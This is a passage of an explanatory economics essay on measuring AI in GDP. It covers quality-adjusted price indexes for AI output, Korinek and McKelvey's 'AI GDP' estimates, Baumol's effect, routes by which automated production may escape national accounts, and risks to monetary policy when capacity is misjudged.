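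Statisticians can also put an AI purchase in the wrong category. If they recorded the imported chips in the example as an intermediate input, investment would rise by only 40 while imports still rose by 60, and the data centre would appear to reduce GDP by 20. Carpinelli and colleagues list this misclassification as one reason official figures may understate AI investment, although nobody has measured how common it is.

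Once AI is in use, the accounts do not separate the companies that make it from those that use it. Highfill and Samuels had to treat both as users, so their AI-intensive group includes cloud and software companies that sold AI. They also could not rely on companies' survey answers, because in 2022 a quarter of the firms surveyed did not know whether they used AI, up from 7 per cent in 2018.

Statistical agencies are working on separate AI accounts, but better categories would solve only part of the problem. Highfill and Samuels want data on what each industry spends on AI, together with price indexes that hold AI's quality constant. If a firm's AI bill stays the same while the models improve, spending data alone cannot show how much more the firm is getting for its money.

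## How should AI output be adjusted for falling prices and rising quality?

To measure how much more AI a firm gets for the same money, statisticians need a price index that holds quality constant. Recent estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7 to 94 per cent a year, depending on the index used.

### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index compares each product's price with the price of the identical product in the previous period and averages the changes. A new product has no earlier price, so it enters the comparison only in its second period. The method works well if sellers cut the price of an old product when a better one comes out. Suppose a chip maker doesn't:

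| Chip | Speed | Price, year 0 | Price, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old basic | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Old fast | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| New basic | 2 | not on sale | 100 |
| New fast | 4 | not on sale | 200 |

In year 1 the old chips are still in the catalogue, though hardly anyone buys them. A matched-model index shows no change in price, because both old chips cost the same as before. But a buyer who wants a speed of 2 now pays 100 instead of 200.

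A hedonic index would show that fall. Statisticians run a regression of prices on a measure of quality:

$$\log p_{it} = \alpha + \beta\theta_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here p is the price of product i in period t, θ is its quality, and β is how much more a better product costs. The change in δ from one period to the next is the price change at constant quality. The regression, fitted to the chips people bought, shows that prices halved.

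Something similar happened with microprocessors. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018), David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel measured chip quality by scores on performance tests. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), they found that the official American producer price index, which tracked the prices of the same models over time, understated the fall in prices once the posted prices of existing chips stopped dropping. The official figures therefore understated chip production.

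American statisticians already adjust computer prices for quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports that, according to the consumer price index, a computer with the features of a typical 2005 machine cost three-quarters less by 2018. For software, the Bureau of Labor Statistics only compares the prices of matched models. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), a spreadsheet with an AI assistant is better than one without, but the software index does not explicitly adjust for this. In one of the note's scenarios, adjusting for quality and correcting a category mismatch would cancel well over half of the index's rise.

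### The price of light

A hedonic index is only as accurate as its measure of quality. In the 1990s the American economist William Nordhaus looked for a product whose quality he could measure over thousands of years, and chose light. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes him experimenting with wood fires, oil lamps and a light meter. He wanted to price light regardless of the device that produced it, so he measured light in lumen-hours. A candle gives off 13 lumens, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours, while a traditional 60-watt bulb takes about 70 minutes.

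*Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, an article on the advocacy site Human Progress, gives figures for efficiency gains that an ordinary price index would miss. Electric filament bulbs produced 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990, while compact fluorescent bulbs produced 68.3 in 1992. A household that switched from the 1990 bulb to the fluorescent one got 4.8 times as much light from the same electricity. If electricity prices stayed the same, the running cost per unit of light fell by 79 per cent, but an index of electricity prices would show no change.

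Light is an unusually easy case because a lumen from a candle and a lumen from a bulb do much the same job. AI has no such unit, so researchers who adjust its price for quality mostly use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

### From electricity to AI output

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada made the most ambitious attempt so far, in May 2026. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, but he did this research in his other posts.

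The calculation starts with electricity because AI companies do not publish how much computing they do. Each type of chip draws a known amount of power, so a projection of data centres' electricity use gives an estimate of how many hours their chips ran. Multiplying those hours by the hourly rent for each type of chip gives total spending on AI computing, including the computing behind free chatbots. The rent used is the lowest contract rate for each chip, held constant over time.

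| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, billions of dollars | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Computing capacity, millions of H100 chips or equivalent | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |

A separate estimate based on worldwide chip sales shows spending growing even faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that computing spending has since grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI, two of the largest developers.

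Korinek and McKelvey then assumed that companies use half of this computing for inference, which means running finished models, and half for training and research. For inference they built a price index from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They sorted models into tiers by capability, tracked the cheapest price in each tier and chained the monthly changes with the Fisher formula. The price of a token, the word fragment by which developers charge, fell about 35-fold a year. But models were also giving longer answers, with benchmark responses growing 2.2-fold a year, so the price of a given amount of useful output fell by

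$$\frac{35}{2.2} \approx 16\text{-fold}$$

which is 94 per cent. Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold in 2024, so the quantity of output grew by

$$2.45 \times 16 \approx 39\text{-fold}$$

For training, they used an estimate that researchers need about two-thirds less computing each year to reach the same performance. Computing capacity grew 3.1-fold, and each unit did almost three times as much, which gives 8.8-fold growth. The equally weighted average of the two is about 24-fold, or growth of roughly 2,300 per cent. That average is a Laspeyres calculation, and a Fisher index of the same two numbers gives about 18.5-fold.

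### AI as a separate island

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure they call AI GDP. They imagine that all the country's data centres and AI laboratories are on an island with no people. The island buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. AI GDP is the value of what the island produces minus the value of what it imports.

| AI GDP, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
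|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Total | 250.7 |

Training counts as investment in models. Chips do not appear because the island imports the ones it installs, so the import cancels out the investment. AI services are valued at 1.5 times inference spending, a mark-up based on what is known about AI companies' margins.

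The $251 billion total is similar to the revenue of American scheduled passenger airlines. It grew by about 145 per cent in 2025 before adjusting for prices. Korinek and McKelvey used a chained Fisher index to calculate that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 per cent in each of 2024 and 2025. Real AI GDP grew faster than AI production because the quantity of electricity and labour the island imported rose much more slowly than the quality-adjusted output it sold.

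### An AI sector bigger than the country

Two years of growth at that rate multiply real AI GDP by 744. That brings it to $31.2 trillion in 2025, in 2023 dollars, more than the roughly $27.8 trillion the whole American economy produced in 2023.

No one would have paid $31 trillion for that output. A given AI answer cost about 250 times as much in 2023 as in 2025, and at the earlier price people would have bought only a tiny fraction of what they used in 2025. The same index can also be run backwards. At 2025 prices, the AI GDP of 2023 is worth

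$$\frac{250.7}{744} \approx \$0.34 \text{ billion}$$

instead of the $42 billion recorded at the time. The index describes one change in quantity, but the dollar figure attached to it depends almost entirely on which year's prices it uses.

The same problem affects any estimate of what AI adds to national growth. In 2024 AI GDP was $102 billion in an economy of about $29.3 trillion, or 0.35 per cent. Its quantity then grew 27.6-fold. If the price and quantity of everything else had stayed the same, total growth at 2024 prices would have been

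$$\frac{29{,}198 + 102.5 \times 27.57}{29{,}300} - 1 = 9.3\%$$

and at 2025 prices

$$\frac{29{,}198 + 250.7}{29{,}198 + 250.7 \div 27.57} - 1 = 0.8\%$$

| Percentage points of growth from AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier year's prices (Laspeyres) | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Later year's prices (Paasche) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fisher | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Official figures already include the extra spending on AI, which is worth about 0.2 points in 2024 and 0.5 in 2025. Subtracting that spending from the Fisher results leaves 1.9 and 4.5 points. Korinek and McKelvey give similar upper bounds, 2 and 4 points, on the growth that official figures could be missing.

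Even the Fisher result is fragile here. Averaging two sets of prices is a sensible compromise when they are close, but these differ by a factor of 16. Chaining the index over shorter steps reduces the problem, because the prices averaged in each step are closer together. If AI output and spending grew smoothly through 2025, a Fisher index chained monthly would put AI's whole contribution at about 1.9 points instead of 5.0.

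Another reason the figures are upper bounds is that firms use much of AI's output as an intermediate input. Suppose the bakery pays 20 for an AI service in both years and bakes the same bread, but statisticians find that the service's quality-adjusted price has halved. The AI supplier's real output rises from 20 to 40. The bakery's real inputs rise by the same 20, so its real value added falls by 20 and real GDP does not change. A better deflator raises real GDP only for AI that goes to final users or counts as investment, as training does. If the accounts adopted Korinek and McKelvey's deflator for training alone, it would contribute about 0.8 points to growth in 2025, using the annual Fisher formula.

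### How fast are AI prices really falling?

Epoch AI's estimate is close to Korinek and McKelvey's. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. By their comparison, the price of AI has been falling four times as fast as DNA sequencing's and 54 times as fast as electricity's in the century to 1973.

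Costs fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost of solving maths problems falls faster than the cost of solving game-based puzzles. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. According to Zhu's summary, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Because AI has no single price, an index also needs weights for different levels of performance.

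Zhu's own index falls much more slowly. It covers the list prices of text and coding models from January 2025 to July 2026, with a measure of capability estimated from thousands of benchmark scores. Prices per token fell by 7 per cent a year in a matched-model index and by about 40 per cent in the main hedonic index, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The average listed price actually rose slightly. In logarithms, the annual change was

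$$0.07 - 0.58 = -0.51$$

where 0.07 is the rise in average prices and 0.58 is the value of the improvement in the models on sale. Half of the fall came in just two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall at all.

The choice of deflator matters far more than any other step in the calculation. If spending grows 2.45-fold in a year, these price measures imply very different growth in output:

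| Price measure | Fall per year | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 4.1-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 92% | 32-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |

The indexes disagree partly because they cover different periods and use different units. Zhu's figures are per token and don't account for longer answers. The indexes also track different products. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each tier, as if every buyer switched to it immediately. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including old models that few people may still use. In the chip example, a regression on all the listings, old and new, gives a fall of 19 per cent instead of 50.

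Zhu tested the effect of weighting by usage on 56 models sold through OpenRouter in 2025. A hedonic price index fell by about 86 per cent when each model counted equally and by 95 per cent when models were weighted by tokens used. That is close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure, though it comes from one marketplace in one year. It suggests that the 40 per cent estimate is too low for what people buy, but buyers with long contracts or software tied to one model may not get the cheapest price.

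A token also may not be the right unit to price, because a cheaper model may use more tokens to finish a task. Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task, but the results were too imprecise to show whether the price had risen or fallen, mainly because the token counts came from a single date.

### Margins and the split of computing

Korinek and McKelvey measure spending by what computing costs, but they deflate it with the prices that customers pay. This is accurate only if AI companies' margins stay the same. If the price of output falls 16-fold while companies cut their mark-up from 1.5 times the cost of computing to 1.2 times, the cost of each unit of output falls only 12.8-fold. The quantity then grows 31-fold, not the 39-fold found by deflating with customer prices.

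The equal split between inference and training rests on anecdotal accounts. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, so even knowing exactly how those three divide theirs would leave most of the total unexplained. AI production would have grown 18-fold in 2024 if 30 per cent of computing went to inference, and 30-fold if 70 per cent did. Output grew very fast under either assumption, provided the price index is right.

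### Do better scores mean more useful AI?

Conversable Economist objects to the 2,000 per cent growth figure because a higher benchmark score may be of no use to someone who wants an email summarised, whereas a lumen is useful to anyone who wants to see in the dark. Extra speed and power may matter less and less beyond a certain point, so a twentyfold increase in quality-adjusted output need not be a twentyfold increase in value. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and add that people often use a more powerful model than a simple task needs.

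Hedonic indexes partly deal with this, because they weight quality by how much more a better product costs. In Zhu's data, an improvement of one standard deviation in capability at first went with a price about 3.5 times as high, but by July 2026 the ratio had fallen to about 1.9. A smaller premium means each further improvement counts for less in the index.

Benchmarks can also mislead if their questions leak into training data, because a model can then score higher without being more capable. Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with such leaks. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but one version of the price index then fell by 32 per cent a year instead of 59 per cent. This is because the index depends on the size of the gaps between models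 as well as their order.

Even a real improvement in AI may add little to output if something else limits production. If the bakery's ovens are full, it will not bake more bread even if its software plans deliveries 39 times better. *Is Software Eating the World* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) argues that official price indexes probably miss much of the fall in AI prices, but that even large price falls can bring only modest gains if firms use AI mainly for tasks that do not limit what they produce.

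### Baumol's effect

The American economist William Baumol described a related limit in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories make far more per worker. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Unless people buy enough more of the cheaper goods to offset their lower relative price, those goods shrink as a share of spending. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly.

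This matters for AI because a product's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its growth in quantity. Light shows how small the result can be. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) takes a 162,000-fold fall in the price of light over 6,000 years, which is 12 in natural logarithms, and a constant spending share of 0.72 per cent:

$$0.0072 \times 12 = 0.086$$

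That makes people about 9 per cent richer than they would be with Babylonian lamps (the figure in the post is 90 per cent, but the correct result from its numbers is 9).

Whether light's share stayed constant is disputed. Jeffrey Tsao's research put it at 0.72 per cent for the past 300 years. Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) reports that a typical middle-class urban household spent about 4 per cent of its income on light in 1800 and less than 1 per cent in the 1990s. Both figures can be right, because Tsao's covers the whole economy, including light bought by businesses. A share stays constant if people use about 10 per cent more for every 10 per cent fall in price, and shrinks if their use grows by less.

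Although AI's price has plunged, AI GDP has so far risen, from about 0.15 per cent of American GDP in 2023 to 0.8 per cent in 2025. Baumol's effect is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts that extend today's growth rates, but it does not show that AI's share is already falling. Korinek and McKelvey cite semiconductors as a precedent. Chip output grew enormously for decades, but the industry's share of GDP remained modest because prices fell almost as fast. If AI's share stayed at 0.8 per cent and its quantity kept growing 27-fold a year, it would add about 2.6 points to annual growth, assuming all of it went to final users. If the share shrank to 0.1 per cent, the same growth in quantity would add about 0.3 points.

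## By what routes could automated production escape the accounts?

A deflator can correct the measured quantity of AI output only if the accounts record a sale. Automation may eliminate that sale or move it somewhere statisticians do not look.

### Work that moves inside the firm

*AI Dark Output*, an article in the chip and AI industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes a firm that used to buy a human resources service for $10,000 and now does the work itself with $10 of AI computing. The article concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990, but it overlooks the change in the buyer's own value added. Suppose the buyer sells $100,000 of goods a year and has no other suppliers.

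| Dollars | Buys the service | Uses AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's sales | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Buyer's purchases | 10,000 | 10 |
| Buyer's value added | 90,000 | 99,990 |
| Service firm's value added | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI supplier's value added | 0 | 10 |
| GDP | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The service firm's sales have disappeared, but the buyer's profit has risen by almost as much. If competition forces the buyer to pass the saving on to customers, nominal GDP falls, but real GDP is unchanged as long as the price index captures the buyer's price cut.

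The $9,990 does vanish if the buyer is a government department, because the accounts value public services at cost. It also vanishes if the buyer is a household, like the family that did its own tax return with a chatbot. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a basic will, which cost about $400 a generation ago, $150 more recently and $0.50 with AI. If 100 families switch from a lawyer to AI, recorded spending drops from $15,000 to $50. Real output stays the same only if statisticians treat a lawyer's will and an AI will as the same product.

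AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. When the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, a consultancy may run one before every meeting. SemiAnalysis thinks such work has real value that shows up only in the computing bill. That is doubtful for a business, because if 500 reviews at $2 each never lead to higher sales or lower costs, they were probably not worth $2,000 apiece.

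The newsletter estimates that today's AI could substantially help with or take over tasks that cost employers about $1.5 trillion in labour, roughly 5 per cent of American GDP. It describes this as exposed labour, not missing output, and most of its evidence shows AI helping workers instead of replacing them. Only work done for governments and households can drop out of GDP in this way, so the loss from existing models taking over existing work would be well below 5 per cent. The effect would be larger on the tables that show what each industry buys from the others.

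### Needs met with less spending

Suppose households in the bread economy throw away a fifth of the bread they buy. A free AI assistant then plans their meals so that they waste nothing. They eat as much as before but spend 200 on bread instead of 250.

Hulten and Nakamura (2018), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, call this output-saving technical change. Economists usually study resource-saving change, in which a bakery learns to make the same loaf with less flour or labour. In the output-saving kind, the improvement is in how consumers turn the things they buy into something they want. For the bread example, it takes one line to write down:

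$$w = e \times q$$

Here q is the amount of bread households buy, e is the share they eat, and w is the amount they eat. The assistant raises e from 0.8 to 1, so w stays at 200 when q falls from 250 to 200. Real GDP falls with q, and no price index would correct for the drop, because each loaf has the same quality and price as before.

Hulten and Nakamura propose an expanded GDP, which is the conventional total plus what people would be willing to pay for free information. The households here would pay up to 50 for the assistant, so expanded GDP would still be 250.

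Nothing in the accounts limits how large this gap could become, because nobody sells the improvement. But GDP falls only if the households keep the 50 or choose to work less. If they spend it on haircuts, GDP returns to 250 and the accounts only miss the gain. The largest survey estimate of what Americans gain from generative AI, $183 billion a year, is about 0.6 per cent of GDP. The gap would be far larger if AI advice replaced a good part of spending on health care or education. However large the gap, a GDP of 200 in the example would still measure production correctly, because the bakery is baking less bread.

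### Production split between countries

A German firm might pay 100 for an AI service that runs in a Norwegian data centre on a model owned in California. If the data centre gets 30 and the model's owner gets 70, the 70 belongs in American GDP. If the developer transfers the model to an Irish subsidiary, the 70 moves to Ireland, much as income from patents did in 2015. World output doesn't change, but statisticians in any one country see only part of the chain. Coyle and Poquiz say tracing the whole chain would require much more detailed trade statistics and tables that link industries across countries.

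Output can also disappear from every country's GDP when two statistical offices apply different rules. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes how this happens with AI chips. Suppose Nvidia pays contractors in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker. The server maker then charges an American data centre $50,000 for the chip in its server.

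| Dollars per chip | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| American GDP | 30,000 | 0 |

Customs forms do not record Nvidia's sale, because the chip has not yet entered or left the United States, and BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that the forms lack the information needed to record such sales. Surveys of intellectual property exports also miss the sale, because nobody pays Nvidia separately for its designs. Taiwan follows the international rule and counts only what its own firms earn, so Nvidia's $30,000 is missing from Taiwanese GDP as well.

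Epoch AI calculates that this omission has recently lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. When it published the report in August 2026, the latest quarterly growth figure was 1.5 per cent. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the error could reach almost two points a year by the end of 2028, but few companies sustain such growth for long.

The omission is mostly confined to the semiconductor industry. It arises only when an American company has a product made abroad and improved there, then sells it abroad without charging separately for the design. Apple also has its phones made abroad, but it sells them in the United States at a mark-up that GDP includes. Epoch AI used an AI agent to check 414 industries for the same pattern and attributed about $140 billion to semiconductors and $4 billion to all the others, though it does not consider the smaller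 figure reliable.

### Trade between AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as buying, selling and negotiating. Statisticians mostly survey registered businesses and collect advertised prices, so they could miss a market in which agents make small trades with one another. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028, describes agents that avoid card fees of 2 to 3 per cent by paying each other in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

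Suppose the bakery's agent pays a café chain's agent 2 for a forecast of bread sales. If statisticians miss both the sale and the purchase, the café chain's measured value added is 2 too low and the bakery's is 2 too high, so GDP is correct. If the bakery reports the purchase but nobody surveys the café chain, GDP is 2 too low. If the bakery instead swapped its sales data for the forecast, the total would not change either, because both are intermediate inputs.

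Sales to households are easier for statisticians to miss. If the agents of 10 million households each earned $300 a year by renting out spare computing time to other households, and no survey covered the income, the accounts would omit $3 billion of output, or about 0.01 per cent of American GDP.

Agents may distort prices more than sales. 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* reports a discussion at Harvard in September 2026 in which Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, described tests of agents against each other. He said that stronger models consistently got better deals from weaker ones, and that the people they represented did not notice. Suppose a hotel advertises a room at 100 but most guests' agents bargain it down to 90. If spending falls by 10 per cent while the price index still uses the advertised price, the accounts will show 10 per cent fewer nights even though the hotel is just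 as full.

McCrory also expects agents to make buying and selling so cheap that the boundaries of firms change. He calls this the "Coase singularity", after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Firms might then buy more from outside, the opposite of the move in-house that SemiAnalysis describes. Neither change would affect GDP by itself. McCrory tested how agents bargain but didn't measure how much they trade, so there is little reason yet to think that agent markets hide a noticeable amount of output.

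### Every sale is someone's income

Because every sale is income for somebody, output that one survey misses usually leaves traces elsewhere. Suppose an AI company that no survey covers sells services worth 100. It pays 50 to rent chips, 20 for electricity and 10 to staff, and keeps 20 as profit:

$$50 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 100$$

The chip owner and the power company report their sales, the employees pay tax on their wages, and the company owes tax on its profit. For all 100 to go uncounted, all these records would have to be missing too. Using an AI agent does not by itself hide the money, because the account the agent uses belongs to a person or a company.

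The income side already records Nvidia's missing exports, since the company pays American staff and American taxes. But comparing gross domestic income with GDP is an imprecise way to find omissions. The missing exports alone should make gross domestic income about 0.3 per cent higher than GDP, yet in the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9 per cent lower. Other errors, including income that Americans do not report to the tax authorities, must therefore come to about 1.2 per cent of GDP. These errors could hide an omission of a few hundred billion dollars, but one worth a tenth of the economy would be hard to miss unless the owners had also moved the income abroad or evaded tax on it.

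Electricity use is harder to conceal than income. Coyle and Poquiz suggest using it as an indicator of AI use, and cite forecasts that power demand from American data centres will grow by 7 to 18 per cent a year to 2030. But electricity use shows only that computers are running, not what their output is worth. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the cost of AI's electricity rose about fivefold from 2023 to 2025, while quality-adjusted AI GDP rose 744-fold.

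The income check has the same limitation. It uses current prices, so it cannot show whether a deflator is right. It also misses the value of anything people get for free, such as the meal planner.

### Output recorded under other names

Much of what AI produces is counted in GDP but not identified separately. If a hospital uses AI to process its paperwork and treats more patients, the extra treatment counts as health care, while the AI bill counts as a purchase of software or computing. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy. Two British surveys, in 2023 and 2024, each found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys usually do not record how much firms spend on it.

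Better purchasing data would still miss changes in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to steam power. If statisticians had compiled supply and use tables during the Industrial Revolution, the tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the move of work from cottages to factories. Statisticians would have had to count factories and the textile workers in towns to see that change.

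### "Ghost GDP" and the labour share

Output can also be recorded correctly but benefit few people. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, gave the name "ghost GDP" to output that appears in the accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its memo, which it calls a scenario and not a prediction, describes companies that replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. In the scenario, profits and GDP rise at first, but by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent and American share prices are 38 per cent below their peak. Actual share prices fell in the week the memo appeared, and Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the memo was partly responsible.

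One company in the memo cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The employees lose $30 million, but AI suppliers receive $15 million more and the company's profit rises by $15 million, so total income is unchanged.

The effect on GDP depends on how much of that income people spend. If employees would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 50 cents, total spending falls from $27 million to $15 million and some goods go unsold. Unsold goods count as investment in inventories, so GDP stays up briefly, until firms cut production. A lasting shortage of buyers would therefore appear as falling GDP rather than as growth that people don't feel.

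Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, made a similar objection, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). It argued that the scenario requires labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing, whereas firms and shareholders reinvest, distribute, pay tax on or spend their profits. It added that replacing office workers on this scale would need so much computing that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Two economists were more dismissive. Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, and Noah Smith called it "just a scary story", according to Daly's *The Convergence Problem*.

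Citadel's reply answers the claim that money would stop circulating, but it does not show that workers would share in the gains. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, British output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period Engels' pause, and he told the *Financial Times* that he thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote in February 2026 that recent American productivity gains had gone largely to profits and that labour income was falling as a share of GDP.

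The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive for their work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, model what AI could do to it by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers as a group could still earn more. Total pay stays the same if the economy grows by

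$$\frac{60}{45} - 1 = 33\%$$

which would take two years at the scenario's peak growth rate of 15.4 per cent. But an average conceals the nearly one in five cognitive workers who are unemployed in that scenario. The level of the labour share also depends on accounting choices, such as which intangibles count as investment.

In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports the Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics, yet could widen inequalities of wealth. Both are possible at once because GDP excludes capital gains, such as a rise in the value of AI companies' shares. Finding such gains would require the balance sheets and data on who owns the shares.

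### Does the human bottleneck limit what can go missing?

Earlier technologies also produced gains that the accounts missed, but studies of computers and the internet found the errors too small to explain slow productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion and do not claim that AI is distorting headline figures much today. They think the errors stayed small because the gains depended on people using the technology. A faster computer still needed an operator, and the value of a free website was limited by the time its visitors could spend on it.

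Suppose a report takes ten hours, four for calculations and six for work that needs a person. A computer that does the calculations instantly cuts the time to six hours, so output per hour rises by 67 per cent. If statisticians missed the entire gain, that would be the size of their error. Faster computers can't raise the gain further, because the other six hours still need a person. If AI takes over five of those six hours, output per hour is ten times the original level, and the possible error is 900 per cent. Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI could remove this limit because it may replace labour, first in cognitive work and later, with better robots, in physical work.

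This shows how large an error could become, but there may not be one. If an AI company sells reports to final users for close to what people used to charge, GDP will include the full amount of those sales. Korinek and McKelvey themselves think AI's prices may fall more slowly once it competes mainly with human workers instead of last year's models. Growth in AI capacity could then show up in GDP suddenly.

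Diane Coyle disputes the assumption that more AI capacity must eventually mean much more growth. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she discusses the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, in which GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year, with unemployment at 12 per cent in the fastest. At those growth rates an economy doubles in about 29, 13 or 5 years. By comparison, Coyle credits the spread of broadband with adding about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

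Coyle objects that such scenarios start from what the technology can supply, when economic value comes from meeting people's needs. Once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, growth has to come from unsolved problems. European scribes produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year before Gutenberg, and printers were making millions of books within fifty years of the first press. Today printing is about 0.5 per cent of British GDP, and electricity generation about 2 per cent. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while spending shifts towards things that depend on trust and human relationships.

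The historical examples are good evidence that an essential technology can become a small industry, but weaker evidence about labour, because a printing press could not do the jobs that former scribes moved into. If people prefer other people as carers, teachers and advisers, Coyle's account holds and GDP will record most of what they pay for. The fictional memo from Citrini Research assumes the opposite. In it, much of what had passed for a relationship turns out to have been inconvenience. Home buyers turn to AI, and commissions for buyers' estate agents fall from 2.5–3 per cent of the price to under 1 per cent.

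AI can progress rapidly while GDP grows slowly, even if the accounts miss no output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline, because new capabilities take a long and unpredictable time to affect the economy.

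## Would poorer measurement weaken governments' control of the economy?

The argument that it would runs as follows:

1. Governments can steer an economy only if they can observe it.
2. Statisticians will observe AI production badly.
3. Governments will therefore lose some of their ability to steer as AI production grows.

The second premise is only partly true. Statisticians are unlikely to lose track of a large amount of money, because every sale creates incomes that they can trace. They could more easily misjudge the volume of output, and economists could misjudge how much the economy can produce. The first premise also needs qualifying, because governments were steering their economies long before anyone compiled national accounts.

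### Steering before statistics

Before 1914 the Bank of England set its interest rate without any estimate of national income. It raised the rate when gold flowed out of its vaults and lowered it when gold came back. This one measure was enough because the Bank's main aim was to keep the pound convertible into gold, and it was not trying to prevent unemployment.

British governments also fought the First World War without national accounts, and prices roughly doubled in four years. In the Second World War, when officials had Keynes's arithmetic and Meade and Stone's accounts, prices rose by about half in six years. The accounts explain only part of the difference, because rationing and price controls were much stricter in the second war.

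How much a government needs to observe depends on what it is trying to do. Keeping output close to capacity is one of the more demanding aims, because nobody can observe capacity directly.

### When capacity grows faster than the central bank thinks

Suppose AI raises the growth of capacity from 2 to 4 per cent a year and output keeps pace, so the true output gap stays at zero. Statisticians measure output correctly, but the central bank still believes that capacity is growing by 2 per cent. After two years it sees output 4 per cent above capacity. Taylor's formula adds half a point to the interest rate for each point of the gap, so the rate is too high by

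$$0.5 \times (4 - 2) \times 2 = 2$$

percentage points. People lose jobs they could have kept, and inflation falls. The fall in inflation partly corrects the mistake, because the formula lowers the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Once inflation is 1.3 points below target, the two effects cancel. But the error grows by another point every year until the bank changes its mind about capacity.

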